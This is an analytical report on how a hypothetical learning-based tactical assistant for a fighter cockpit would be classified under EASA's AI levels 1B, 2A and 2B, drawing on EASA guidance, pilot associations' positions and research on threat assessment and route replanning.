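# Classifying a learning-based tactical cockpit assistant under EASA's AI levels 1B, 2A and 2B

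## EASA's AI levels and the fighter assistant to be classified

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies civil aircraft and drafts the EU's civil aviation safety rules. It has a scale for sorting aviation systems that contain artificial intelligence by how a person and the machine divide decisions, actions and authority. The levels run from 1A, where the system only improves the information in front of a pilot or controller, to 3B, where it decides and acts with nobody involved.

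Most of the difficulty in classifying the assistant lies in the middle of EASA's scale. At Level 1B, the machine helps a person choose among courses of action, but the person decides. At Level 2A, which EASA calls cooperation, the machine carries out tasks toward the person's goal while the person keeps full authority. At Level 2B, which EASA calls collaboration, the person and machine share a goal and a common picture of the situation, and they can change how they divide the work as it proceeds. The machine also holds part of the authority.

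EASA wrote these definitions for civil aviation, and its examples are automatic landings, radio frequencies and drone fleets. A learning-based assistant in a fighter cockpit is harder to classify because it might rank threats, replan the route and assign tasks to the uncrewed aircraft flying alongside, all within a few minutes, and these functions may not belong at the same level. Neither EASA nor any military authority appears to have published a classification of such an assistant. Any level assigned to it must therefore be inferred from the civil definitions, and depends heavily on how one reads a few short phrases in them.

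EASA defines the levels in detail in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, Issue 02. According to the paper, the three broad levels follow the stages in the aviation industry's forecasts. Most companies planned to start with assisting functions, then move to teams of people and machines, and only later seek more autonomy.

EASA uses the level and the system's criticality (how much harm a failure could do) to determine which of the concept paper's objectives the applicant, the company seeking approval, has to show it meets. The applicant classifies its own system, has to justify the classification, and should assume the higher level if in doubt. The level does not depend on technical sophistication. A very large neural network that only predicts where traffic will be in two minutes would be 1A, while a small one that chooses and sets the flaps by itself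 would be at least 2A.

### From four functions to six levels

EASA's scale is based on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 paper by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They divided human information processing into four stages and argued that a machine can perform an equivalent of each. EASA adopts all four stages.

Information acquisition is the sensing and registering of input data, as when a warning receiver picks up a radar signal. Information analysis covers working memory and inference: working out that the signal belongs to a missile battery, and how far that battery can reach. Decision-making is selection among alternatives, such as turning away, descending or jamming the radar. Action implementation is the execution of whatever the decision-maker chose. (The fighter examples are illustrations; EASA gives none.)

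Parasuraman and colleagues allowed automation to range from low to high within each function. EASA next drew on HARVIS, a research project that Javier Nuñez and colleagues reported on in 2019. HARVIS separated automation that supports a person in performing a function from automation that performs the function itself. EASA then divided the second kind further, according to how closely the user directs or watches the machine, which gave six levels in all.

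| Level | EASA's name | Function given to the machine | User's authority | Example in Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Support to acquiring and analysing information | Full | Organising, predicting or combining incoming information for the user |
| 1B | Human assistance | Support to decision-making | Full | A user validates or amends a suggested radio frequency |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | The system continues an automatic landing at decision height; the pilot can still go around |
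| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | An operator of a drone fleet ends one drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | None |

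The user has full authority at levels 1A, 1B and 2A, so 1B and 2A differ only in the machine's function. It supports the user's choice at 1B and carries out a task at 2A. Both authority and function change between 2A and 2B.

Under EASA's guidance, a system crosses from 1A to 1B when it supports the selection of a course of action, even if it shows the user only some of the possible options or there are only two. At 2A, the machine may make a decision automatically that the user can overrule, as with the automatic landing, or carry out a decision the user has made, as when an assistant configures the aircraft for an approach. At 2B, the machine must also be able to share situation awareness with the user and readjust the division of tasks in real time.

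That last condition depends on two terms. The allocation scheme is the set of tasks that could go to either the user or the machine, and the allocation pattern is who holds which task at a given moment. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

### Authority, and what the user can stop

Authority has a narrow meaning here. EASA defines it as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the team. Four terms then describe what the user keeps once the machine acts automatically:

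- Directed (2A): the user can actively monitor the machine's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. This is full authority.
- Supervised (2B): the user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the machine takes some decisions and performs some actions in relative independence, while the two maintain shared situation awareness. This is partial authority.
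- Safeguarded (3A): the user oversees the operation and, upon an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it. This is limited authority, though the user may regain partial or full authority depending on events and on the concept of operations, the applicant's description of how people will use the system.
- Non-supervised (3B): there is no user in the operation, and so no one to override anything.

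The definition of authority fits Level 2A awkwardly. In the automatic landing, the machine continues past decision height without the pilot's approval. Taken literally, the definition would count this as a decision by the machine and give it some authority. EASA still counts the pilot's authority as full, because the pilot could check the decision and go around. In practice, the scale seems to base authority on whether the user can intervene at least as much as on what the machine may do without approval.

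The difference between directed and supervised is therefore small. The user has the same power to intervene in actions at both levels, but at 2B loses the cross-check on every decision. Even that difference is not clear-cut, because elsewhere in Issue 02 EASA requires for both 2A and 2B that the user can intervene in every decision "and/or" action of the machine. An applicant could meet this requirement with control over actions alone.

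EASA also defines all of these as capabilities of the user, so it matters how much time the user has. A pilot who would need ten seconds to cross-check a decision that is useful for only three has the capability in principle but can't use it in time. Issue 02's definitions set no time limit. EASA (2026) warns, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors, that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which is a demanding test for a fighter.

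Responsibility changes more abruptly than authority across the levels. The user remains accountable for the operation throughout Level 2, and EASA regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice. At Level 3, where the machine has full authority to make and carry out decisions, EASA expects the transfer of responsibility to need special treatment.

### Why the scale does not bind a fighter programme

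Two European laws govern this field, and both exclude military use. The first, the Basic Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, gives EASA its powers. Article 2 excludes aircraft, along with their engines, parts and remote-control equipment, while they carry out military, customs, police or firefighting activities. The exclusion depends on the activity rather than the type of aircraft, so it covers a fighter on a combat mission.

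Article 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has a similar exclusion for AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that adapted a fighter's route planner for airliners could not rely on the exclusion for the civil version.

Issue 02 has the same limits, since EASA intends it for safety-related and environmental applications in the domains that the Basic Regulation covers. It would not bind a civil manufacturer either. EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, and says the agency may use these objectives in individual certification projects until formal rules exist.

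A fighter programme that used the levels would therefore do so voluntarily. European defence ministries have set a precedent by modelling a common set of military airworthiness requirements on EASA's civil rules, and a shared vocabulary helps where the same companies build for both markets. But the classification would not bring EASA approval, and a national military authority would have to decide what a given level required of the programme.

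The borrowed scale also does not cover the use of force. Recommendations to jam a radar and to change radio frequency both count as support to decision-making, provided the pilot makes the choice. Other frameworks are needed to assess whether an attack is lawful and whether the pilot has enough information to judge that.

### Where the documents stand in December 2026

EASA published its first guidance, which covered only Level 1, in December 2021. It released a draft of Issue 02 on 24 February 2023 (EASA, 2023) and the final version in March 2024. Issue 02 is still the latest final version of the concept paper, and the definitions above come from it.

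EASA is developing binding rules separately, under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02. Its four parts are a regulatory framework that responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, generic guidance on how to comply, and then two rounds of adaptation to particular fields of aviation. The regulations that EASA intends to amend are all civil and cover areas including airworthiness, air operations, drones, crew licensing and air traffic management.

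The first product of this task was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of draft rules that EASA published for comment on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, the notice proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it prepares the industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists classification among the notice's main subjects, so some version of the levels is moving from guidance toward regulation.

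Progress since then has been slow. The consultation was to last three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), which would have ended it in February. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending on 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second notice, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, was planned for 2026 but had not been issued by September.

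EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It took comments until 12 August and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026). In early December, EASA's consultation page still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3".

Approvals of actual systems have lagged behind the guidance. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency had a framework that would allow it to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) reports that the first applications were expected within the following 12 months and were likely to be systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by traffic detection. Both are very different from a machine that shares a mission with a pilot,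 and neither article mentions an approved Level 2 system.

The cockpit assistants that companies are now showing to EASA also tend to leave decisions to the crew. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition at the agency's September 2026 conference. It helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty, and AVweb quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker." On that description it would be a 1B system, though the company may classify it differently.

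### What the 2026 draft changes

Issue 02 covers supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the data carry no labels. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by acting in an environment and adjusting to rewards and penalties. It also requires the model to be "frozen" at the time of approval, which rules out systems that keep learning in service. The guidance covers systems only up to Level 2, although the table runs up to 3B.

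Issue 02's guidance on assuring training does not cover reinforcement learning, which matters for a fighter assistant because practice in simulated combat is an obvious way to train one. An applicant could still assign a level to an assistant trained this way, because the classification rules are in the chapter on trustworthiness analysis, whose objectives EASA applies to all types of learning.

Proposed Issue 03 fills that gap. The techniques it adds include reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons over explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also adds guidance on Level 3 operations in which the user is remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of Level 3 oversight: remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which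 an independent system does the monitoring instead of a person.

The draft also adds a new bottom level, Level 0, at which AI gathers and analyses information automatically, with no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision. According to mefby, Levels 0 and 1 differ only in whether a user interacts with the system. In its September conference paper, EASA attributes the four levels to its AI roadmap of May 2023, but Issue 02, published ten months after the roadmap, attributes only three to it. Level 0 therefore looks like a later addition. It has little bearing on an assistant that addresses the pilot directly, except perhaps for its background signal processing.

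The draft seems to keep the existing distinction between 2A and 2B. mefby describes cooperation (2A) as the AI helping users reach their own goals, and collaboration (2B) as pursuing a shared goal with shared situation awareness and communication, which is close to Issue 02. However, the essay uses "human-AI teaming" for 2B alone, while Issue 02 uses it for both levels. If the draft uses the term as the essay does, a designer who calls a product a "teammate" would imply that it is 2B, the higher level. Issue 02 is still the safer basis for classification, since it is final and the rulemaking task builds on it.

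### The test assistant

The system to be classified is hypothetical. It corresponds to no particular product, and the name "test assistant" refers only to the specification below.

EASA has applicants describe a system in a set order before they classify it, and the same order works for a fighter. Applicants first identify the users and their roles, then the goals and "high-level tasks" that each user pursues with the machine, and then the system itself. They then set out the concept of operations, including its division of tasks and its scenarios, and finally analyze the system's functions.

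The test assistant has one user, the pilot of a crewed fighter. Several uncrewed combat aircraft, called wingmen, fly with the fighter and take tasks from it. The pilot's goal is to complete the mission and bring the aircraft home. The assistant helps the pilot do this in three ways.

The assistant combines what the sensors on the fighter and the wingmen detect, ranks the threats by danger, and recommends a response such as turning away or jamming. The pilot can follow the recommendation, ignore it or choose another response.

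The assistant proposes a new route when the situation changes. The aircraft's path stays the same until the pilot accepts the proposal. The assistant then flies the new route, and the pilot can take back the controls.

The assistant assigns sensing and jamming tasks to the wingmen and changes those assignments as the fight develops. For example, it may have one wingman search for radars while another jams them, then swap their tasks a minute later.

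Only the pilot releases weapons. The assistant cannot fire or order a wingman to fire. EASA excludes from classification any task that the human performs alone, so the decision to release weapons, the most serious of the flight, does not count toward the assistant's level, but the threat ranking that the pilot consults beforehand does.

The model is frozen after training and does not learn during or between missions, so it meets Issue 02's condition on learning after training. The specification leaves the training method open. If the developer used reinforcement learning, only the 2026 draft would cover the assurance of that training.

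EASA asks for scenarios, each a sequence of actions that follows from a triggering event. The following short scenario shows how the assistant's functions work together. A missile battery's radar switches on ahead of the fighter. The assistant moves the battery to the top of the threat list, recommends avoiding it under cover of jamming, and draws a route to the south, which the pilot accepts. While the assistant flies the turn, it takes one wingman off its search task and sets it to jam the radar. Two minutes later that wingman's jammer fails, and the assistant gives the job to another, which leaves part of the sky unsearched. The pilot made one explicit decision, to accept the route. The assistant made at least two other choices that affected the pilot's safety, both about the wingmen's tasks.

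The specification leaves open how the pilot takes part in those two choices. The assistant might wait for the pilot to approve each reassignment. It might announce the change and proceed after a few seconds unless the pilot objects, which is called a veto window here. Or it might simply make the change and update the display. The wingmen would do the same things in all three cases, but the pilot's authority, in EASA's sense, would differ.

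## The case for Level 1B: the assistant advises and the pilot decides

The test assistant looks most like a Level 1B system when it assesses threats, because it recommends a response and nothing happens until the pilot acts. If it did nothing else, there would be little reason to classify it at a higher level.

### From sensor data to a recommended response

A threat function starts by fusing sensor data. The fighter's radar, its warning receiver and its wingmen's sensors may all detect the same object at slightly different times and positions. Fusion software works out which detections come from the same object and merges them into a track, a running estimate of its position and motion.

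The next step is to identify the emitter. Radars transmit in recognisable patterns, so a model can learn to match a signal to a type of radar and the weapon it serves. Lockheed Martin (2026) flight-tested a model that works inside the F-35's fusion system and puts its own identification on the pilot's display. The company describes this trial, Project Overwatch, as the first such use of a tactical AI model in flight. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Lockheed Martin applies AI to strengthen F-35 Lightning II combat identification*, the model resolved ambiguous emitter identities.

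An aircraft that keeps its radar off has to be identified by how it moves and how strongly it reflects radar. Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026), in *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, built a system that does this and then estimates the target's intent. They simulated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types of target, including fighters, bombers, airliners and air-to-air missiles, and cut each flight into one-second pieces. Three separate classifiers identified the type correctly 74% to 81% of the time. Combining the three and carrying the result forward from one second to the next raised accuracy to 88%.

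Bombers and airliners were hard to tell apart because their simulated motion and radar reflections were so similar. The system can assign its belief to the pair, "bomber or airliner", instead of guessing. Bhutia and colleagues count that answer as correct when they score whole flights if the target is either one. This is a sensible way to express uncertainty, but the pilot would still need to find out which it was.

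The system's estimate of intent reflects little more than whether the target is flying as an attacker would. It combines the danger associated with the target's type with the geometry of the encounter, measured as how much of each second the target spent closing on the fighter, pointing at it, or pointing at it from behind. A decision tree then labels the target hostile, suspicious or non-hostile, with 93% accuracy on the simulated data.

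The system updates that label using Dempster's rule, a method for combining two bodies of evidence. In the simplest case, the rule multiplies the old and new belief in each label, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a target has so far looked 99% likely to be harmless, and one second of new evidence points 90% toward hostile. The products are 0.009 for hostile and 0.099 for harmless, so belief that the target is hostile rises only to about 8%. "Hostile" would become the likelier label after three such seconds. Bhutia and colleagues avoid this lag by measuring how strongly the new evidence conflicts with the old. If the conflict exceeds a set threshold, the system drops the old belief and starts again from the new evidence.

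The assistant also has to estimate how far each threat's weapons can reach. *PoKER* (2026) uses machine learning to estimate the probability that an air-to-air missile kills its target, but it relies on classified data, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce its results.

Ranking then combines these estimates. *A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026), which concerns air defence and does not use machine learning, ranks targets by range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack. In an analytic hierarchy process, people compare the criteria in pairs, such as how much more intent matters than speed, and their answers are converted into weights. A learning-based assistant might derive its weights from training data instead. Either way, the ranking depends on a judgement about which dangers matter most.

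The last step is to recommend a response. *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system from Saab and the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that recommends evasive manoeuvres to the operator of an uncrewed aircraft under missile attack. It considers eight manoeuvres, one for each main compass direction. For each manoeuvre, the researchers simulated 50,000 encounters between an F-16 and a single missile, and trained a neural network to predict the miss distance, which is the closest the missile would come to the aircraft.

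With several missiles in the air, the system predicts a miss distance for every combination of manoeuvre and missile. It gives each manoeuvre the smallest of its predicted distances, since the missile that comes closest is the one that matters, and then recommends the manoeuvre with the largest of those minimums. If $d(m,k)$ is the predicted miss distance for manoeuvre $m$ and missile $k$, the recommendation is

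$$m^* = \arg\max_m \min_k d(m,k).$$

The operator sees a ring around an aircraft icon, coloured from green to red according to the predicted miss distance in each direction. In a test with three missiles, south was the safest heading. East was also fairly safe, and Scukins and colleagues note that it might suit the mission better because the nose-mounted radar could keep some of the enemy in view. The colours reflect only miss distance, so the operator has to weigh safety against the mission. This is a strong practical argument for leaving the decision with a person, at least for a system of this design.

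### Where 1A ends and 1B begins

Fusion, identification and the estimation of intent and weapon reach all organise, predict or combine information. EASA classifies such functions as Level 1A, however complex the models behind them. Project Overwatch's identifications and Bhutia and colleagues' labels would therefore both be 1A outputs.

The coloured ring is different because it describes the operator's options. A red segment shows what would probably happen if the aircraft flew that way. This helps the operator choose between courses of action, so the ring would be Level 1B even if the system did not single out the safest heading.

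A prediction can also move an assistant from Level 1A to 1B when it concerns something the pilot might do. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) used 10,316 simulated engagements to train a model that predicts how well a new engagement would serve a defensive mission. The model outputs a single number, which the pilot uses to decide whether to engage. That is a choice between two options, which EASA counts as enough for 1B.

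EASA's example of 1B is an application that listens to air traffic control, recognises a radio frequency in the controller's speech and suggests it to the pilot, who has to validate it before tuning the radio. EASA classifies the application as 1B because it gathers information and offers it for validation before anyone acts on it. The test assistant's recommendation to avoid a missile battery has the same structure, although the stakes are much higher.

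The two cases differ in how easily the pilot can check the advice. An airline pilot has usually heard the controller too, and can ask for the frequency again. A fighter pilot has no comparable way to verify the predicted miss distances for eight manoeuvres against three missiles. EASA's definition of 1B does not require an independent check, but the airline example is more reassuring because the pilot can make one.

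Issue 02 is less clear about who must carry out the chosen action. Its overview of the levels assigns all actions at Level 1 to the user, but a note in the detailed guidance allows automatic action at Level 1 and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The radio example agrees with the note, since the pilot may tune the frequency by hand or the system may send it to the avionics once the pilot accepts it. EASA expects a different level of assessment in the two cases, but classifies the application as a whole as 1B. This ambiguity doesn't affect the threat function if the pilot flies the turn and switches on the jammer by hand.

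### A ranked list with no recommendation

An assistant that only ranked threats by danger, without recommending a response, would be organising information according to a criterion, which is almost exactly how EASA describes Level 1A. If a missile battery topped the list, the pilot would still have to choose between turning, descending, jamming and pressing on.

The argument for 1B is that the order of the list may determine what the pilot does next. If squadron procedure is to deal with the first threat on the list, or if the cockpit's targeting controls select it by default, the ranking in effect determines the target. The list would then be supporting a decision about whom to engage, even if the designer described it as a display of information. A list that left items out, showing only three of twelve possible targets, would also narrow the pilot's choice and could still count as 1B.

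The answer therefore depends on the concept of operations. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask what decision or action a system may influence, which works well here. A list used to keep track of danger would be 1A, while one used to pick the next target would be 1B. Most fighter pilots would probably use the list for both, and EASA's instruction to assume the higher level when in doubt would then make it 1B. The test assistant also recommends a response, so its threat function is 1B however the list itself is classified.

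### Who wants AI kept to advice

Airline pilots' associations have argued most clearly for limiting AI to this role. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) represents pilots in Europe, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) does so worldwide. In their joint position paper of December 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they argue that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot then chooses one, or none, and starts any action that follows.

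This is stricter than 1B in one respect. EASA accepts a single suggested frequency as support to decision-making, provided the pilot can amend it. An assistant that recommended only "turn south" might therefore meet EASA's definition without giving the associations what they want, whereas a display like the coloured ring would come closer. But the associations are more permissive than a strict reading of Level 1 in accepting automation fed by AI, as long as the pilot can override it.

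ECA and IFALPA mainly argue that if a pilot and an AI system shared decisions, it could become unclear who was liable for the outcome, and people might make choices to protect themselves from blame. They also argue that pilots who remain accountable need a matching degree of control. ECA has taken the same position on EASA's proposed rules. Halldale quotes it as saying that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority".

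The associations' terms do not always match EASA's. In its August 2025 concept paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) calls for "collaborative systems" that assist human decisions rather than replace them. EASA uses "collaboration" for Level 2B, where the machine holds part of the authority, which is close to the opposite of what ECA wants.

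These documents concern civil flying, and the associations do not speak for fighter pilots, but some of their reasoning also applies to air combat. ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system may produce made-up solutions outside the conditions it was designed for, without making this clear to the user. Scukins and colleagues found a related problem in a test with six missiles launched from very long range. Their training data covered launches from 40 to 80 kilometres, and beyond that range the network gave an overconfident estimate. An enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that the training data did not cover, so a fighter pilot may need the freedom to reject advice even more than an airline pilot does.

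Support from military projects is more mixed. MATE, a language-model tool that Dantas developed at a Brazilian research institute, is the purest adviser among them. It answers pilots' questions about tactics from the text of manuals (*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, Dantas, 2026). Three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated its answers to five questions, and the three language models tested averaged between 4.00 and 4.40 out of 5. Three raters are too few to establish much about quality, and use in the cockpit is still only a possible application.

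Saab's flights with Centaur, an AI agent made by the defence company Helsing, show how much the wording of an announcement can affect the level a system appears to fit. Saab wrote that Centaur "cued the pilot to fire" in a statement reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025). Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* describes the agent as having "issued fire commands" on the same flights. The second wording suggests that the agent had already made the decision rather than advised the pilot, but if the pilot still had to fire, the pilot's authority was the same in both accounts. Centaur also flew the aircraft through combat manoeuvres, so only its role in firing could support a 1B classification.

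### When the pilot has only seconds

The most serious objection to 1B is that a pilot under attack may have time only to approve the recommendation. Scukins and colleagues' system needed 0.178 seconds to assess six missiles on a desktop processor. A pilot could not check that calculation quickly enough for the check to be useful, and might soon stop trying. On this view, the assistant makes the decision and the pilot only approves it, as a 2A or 2B system would allow.

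How often this happens depends on the fight. In long-range combat a missile can be in the air for several minutes, so the pilot has time to compare headings and think about the mission. In another of Scukins and colleagues' tests, with four missiles fired at close range, one hit the aircraft 34 seconds after launch. Every heading on the ring was red, so the pilot had no safe recommendation to accept. The objection applies mainly between these extremes, when one option is clearly better than the rest and the pilot must take it quickly.

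In Issue 02, EASA's levels describe how authority is allocated. An assistant that cannot act until the pilot agrees has no authority in EASA's sense, even if the pilot agrees every time. The level also reflects the system's full capability and does not change during a flight, so a pilot's habits or workload on a given day would not alter it.

The radio example supports this reading. EASA notes a risk of complacency and over-reliance on the suggested frequencies, but leaves it to the safety assessment and keeps the application at 1B. The same treatment would suit the threat function. A developer would still have to address over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for example, studies it by showing people an AI recommendation after they have identified an aircraft themselves.

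The reply works only while the assistant needs the pilot's agreement before it starts jamming. If it started because the pilot had failed to object within a few seconds, it would be acting without approval, and the argument for 1B would no longer apply. The argument also doesn't extend easily to the assistant's other work, because the assistant flies the routes that the pilot accepts and may reassign the wingmen by itself.

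## The case for Level 2A: the pilot directs and the assistant carries out

Level 2A fits the test assistant best when it replans the route. The pilot decides whether to take the new route and, if so, the assistant flies it. This goes beyond advice, but the assistant acts on the pilot's order, and the pilot can take back the controls at any moment.

### From a new threat to a new route

A mission usually starts with a route planned on the ground. Larger fixed-wing aircraft typically combine this global plan with local planning in flight to steer around whatever has changed and then return to the original path (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *RFPPO*). The test assistant does the local planning.

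A replanner of this kind works from a risk map, which divides the airspace into cells and estimates how dangerous each second of flight in each cell would be. When a missile battery's radar switches on, the risk rises in every cell that the missiles can reach, except where hills hide the aircraft from the radar. The replanner then searches the updated map for routes and discards any that the aircraft could not fly or lacks the fuel for.

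Suppose a route spends $t_i$ seconds in cell $i$, where the risk of being shot down is $\lambda_i$ per second. The chance of losing the aircraft somewhere along the route is then

$$P = 1 - e^{-\sum_i \lambda_i t_i}.$$

The planner can't just minimise $P$, because the safest route is often to fly home. It has to put risk, fuel and lateness on a single scale. In the following example, with invented numbers, a route gets one penalty point for each percentage point of risk and one for each 100 kg of fuel. The table shows the total for two possible lateness penalties.

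| | Direct route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Time within the battery's reach | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Risk per second there | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Chance of losing the aircraft | 16.5% | 1.5% |
| Fuel | 1,200 kg | 1,600 kg |
| Delay at the target | None | 3 minutes |
| Total cost at 2 points per minute late | 28.5 | 23.5 |
| Total cost at 5 points per minute late | 28.5 | 32.5 |

With the same threat and aircraft, the planner offers the southern route at two points per minute and the direct route, which carries eleven times the risk, at five. The higher value might apply when other aircraft are relying on the fighter to arrive on time. The planner switches routes at about 3.7 points per minute.

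The proposed route then appears on the display for the pilot to accept or reject.

This example leaves out some things that real planners have to cope with, such as incomplete knowledge of the threats. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (2022) describes earlier work on planning paths for military use, based on the aircraft's current estimate of its surroundings and taking threats, wind and other aircraft into account.

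Another is computing time. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning and Search for Flight Trajectory Planning* (2025) concerns civil flights, such as one diverting because a passenger is critically ill. A model trained by reinforcement learning proposes a rough route, and a conventional search then looks for a good route close to it. This cut computing time by up to half, with a negligible or moderate loss in route quality.

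The enemy can also learn. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) treats military routing as a game between Blue, who picks routes, and Red, who tries to disrupt them. If Blue always picks the route that scores best, Red can predict the route and wait there, even if the scoring accounts for Red. The usual remedy in game theory is to choose at random among several good routes.

### A learned replanner for low-level flight

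Xue and colleagues built a planner for large and medium-sized aircraft flying low over rough ground, and they mention fighter jets among the aircraft that need such planning. The planner's neural network receives the aircraft's position relative to its start and target, the nearest point of each observable obstacle, and the aircraft's height, heading and climb angle.

The network sets four numbers that shape an imaginary flow of fluid around the obstacles, rather than choosing the next point on the route directly. These numbers control how strongly the ground pushes the aircraft upwards, how strongly an obstacle pushes it away, and the strength and direction of the flow along the obstacle's surface. The planner moves the aircraft along this flow, then adjusts the path so that the aircraft can physically fly it. The calculation includes the obstacles' speed, so the path can bend around a moving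 threat.

The network was trained by reinforcement learning. A conventional planner supplied global route information during training, but the network doesn't need a global plan in use. Xue and colleagues tested it on maps of real terrain, where it completed long flights without collisions and kept to paths the aircraft could fly.

However, the planner treats threats only as obstacles to go around. The paper's summary of the reward function includes obstacle avoidance, terrain and safe flight, but not fuel or time on target. An assistant that weighed risk against the mission, as in the worked example, would need more than this planner provides.

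### Why this looks like cooperation

EASA's Issue 02 describes cooperation as work toward the user's goal. A new route around the missile battery serves the pilot's goal, and the assistant has no separate goal.

The division of tasks also has to be predefined, but it can still change. EASA gives the example of a system that manages altitude. In cruise it may only monitor and manage speed, while in the initial climb it may also control the flaps, ailerons and thrust. A replanner's tasks can change in a similar way. The assistant proposes, the pilot accepts, the assistant steers, and the pilot may take back the controls. The pilot triggers each handover, which follows a rule that the designers wrote in advance.

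A cooperating system must also give the user informative feedback on its decisions or actions. EASA wants any system that has to provide explanations to give the information before an action that would affect how the flight proceeds. Its example is lowering the undercarriage, which changes the aircraft's performance. The system should tell the crew first, whether or not they have to acknowledge the message. The assistant should surely do the same before a sharp turn at low level. Once the turn has begun, the display should show which part of the route the assistant is flying and what comes next.

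EASA says that cooperation follows a "directive approach" but doesn't define the phrase. It most naturally means that the user gives an order and the system carries it out. Accepting a route is such an order, even though the assistant suggested the route.

Cooperation does not require shared situation awareness, and EASA does not regard communication as essential to it. Suppose the pilot rejects the southern route because another crew has radioed that there is a second battery there. At 2A, the assistant only has to drop the proposal, not understand or discuss the pilot's reason. However, a replanner that could not take in the report might well propose the same route again a minute later.

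### The approach and the automatic landing

Flying an accepted route has the same structure as EASA's approach example, in which an assistant configures the aircraft after the pilot has decided to land. The replanner does more than the approach assistant because it also proposes the route. The proposal alone would be Level 1B, but EASA gives a system the highest level that any of its functions reaches, so the replanner's level depends on its execution of the route.

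The automatic landing is different because the system itself decides to continue at decision height, the lowest point at which the crew must choose between landing and going around. A fighter equivalent would be a replanner that turned south as soon as the radar switched on and let the pilot cancel the turn.

That comparison is somewhat too favourable to the replanner, because the pilot would have the same formal power to intervene but would find it harder to use. A pilot who monitors an automatic landing knows when the decision will come, has prepared for it, and has a well-rehearsed manoeuvre ready if it is wrong. A self-starting replanner could turn the aircraft at any moment, perhaps while the pilot was looking at something else, and going back to the old route might be dangerous by then.

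### Two readings of "directed decision"

One of the two examples fits EASA's table of levels better than the other. The table describes a 2A system as "directed decision and automatic action implementation" and a 2B system as "supervised automatic decision and action implementation", so the decision is automatic only at 2B.

This suggests a narrow reading of Level 2A, in which the user makes the decision and the system automates only the action. The approach assistant fits this reading, but the automatic landing does not.

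On a broad reading, a 2A system may decide by itself as long as the user can monitor the decision and override it. Most of Issue 02 supports this reading. EASA defines "directed" partly as the user's ability to cross-check the system's decisions, which makes sense only if the system makes decisions. In its guidance on boundaries, EASA attributes automatic decision-making to both 2A and 2B. It also requires a 2A system to give feedback early enough for the user to "double check or veto" any decision or action.

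EASA's more recent wording fits the broad reading but doesn't confirm it. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA describes Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". This covers 2A and 2B together, so the automatic decisions could all belong to 2B.

The level of a self-starting replanner depends on which reading is used. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024), which concerns civil air mobility, includes such an algorithm. The algorithm estimates how long the aircraft can stay in the air by dividing the remaining energy by the rate of use, and how long the rest of the flight will take by dividing the remaining distance by the speed. It uses these times and the probability of a hazard to decide whether to reroute or continue. If it reroutes, it compares paths to possible landing sites by distance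 and by the chance of losing control on the way.

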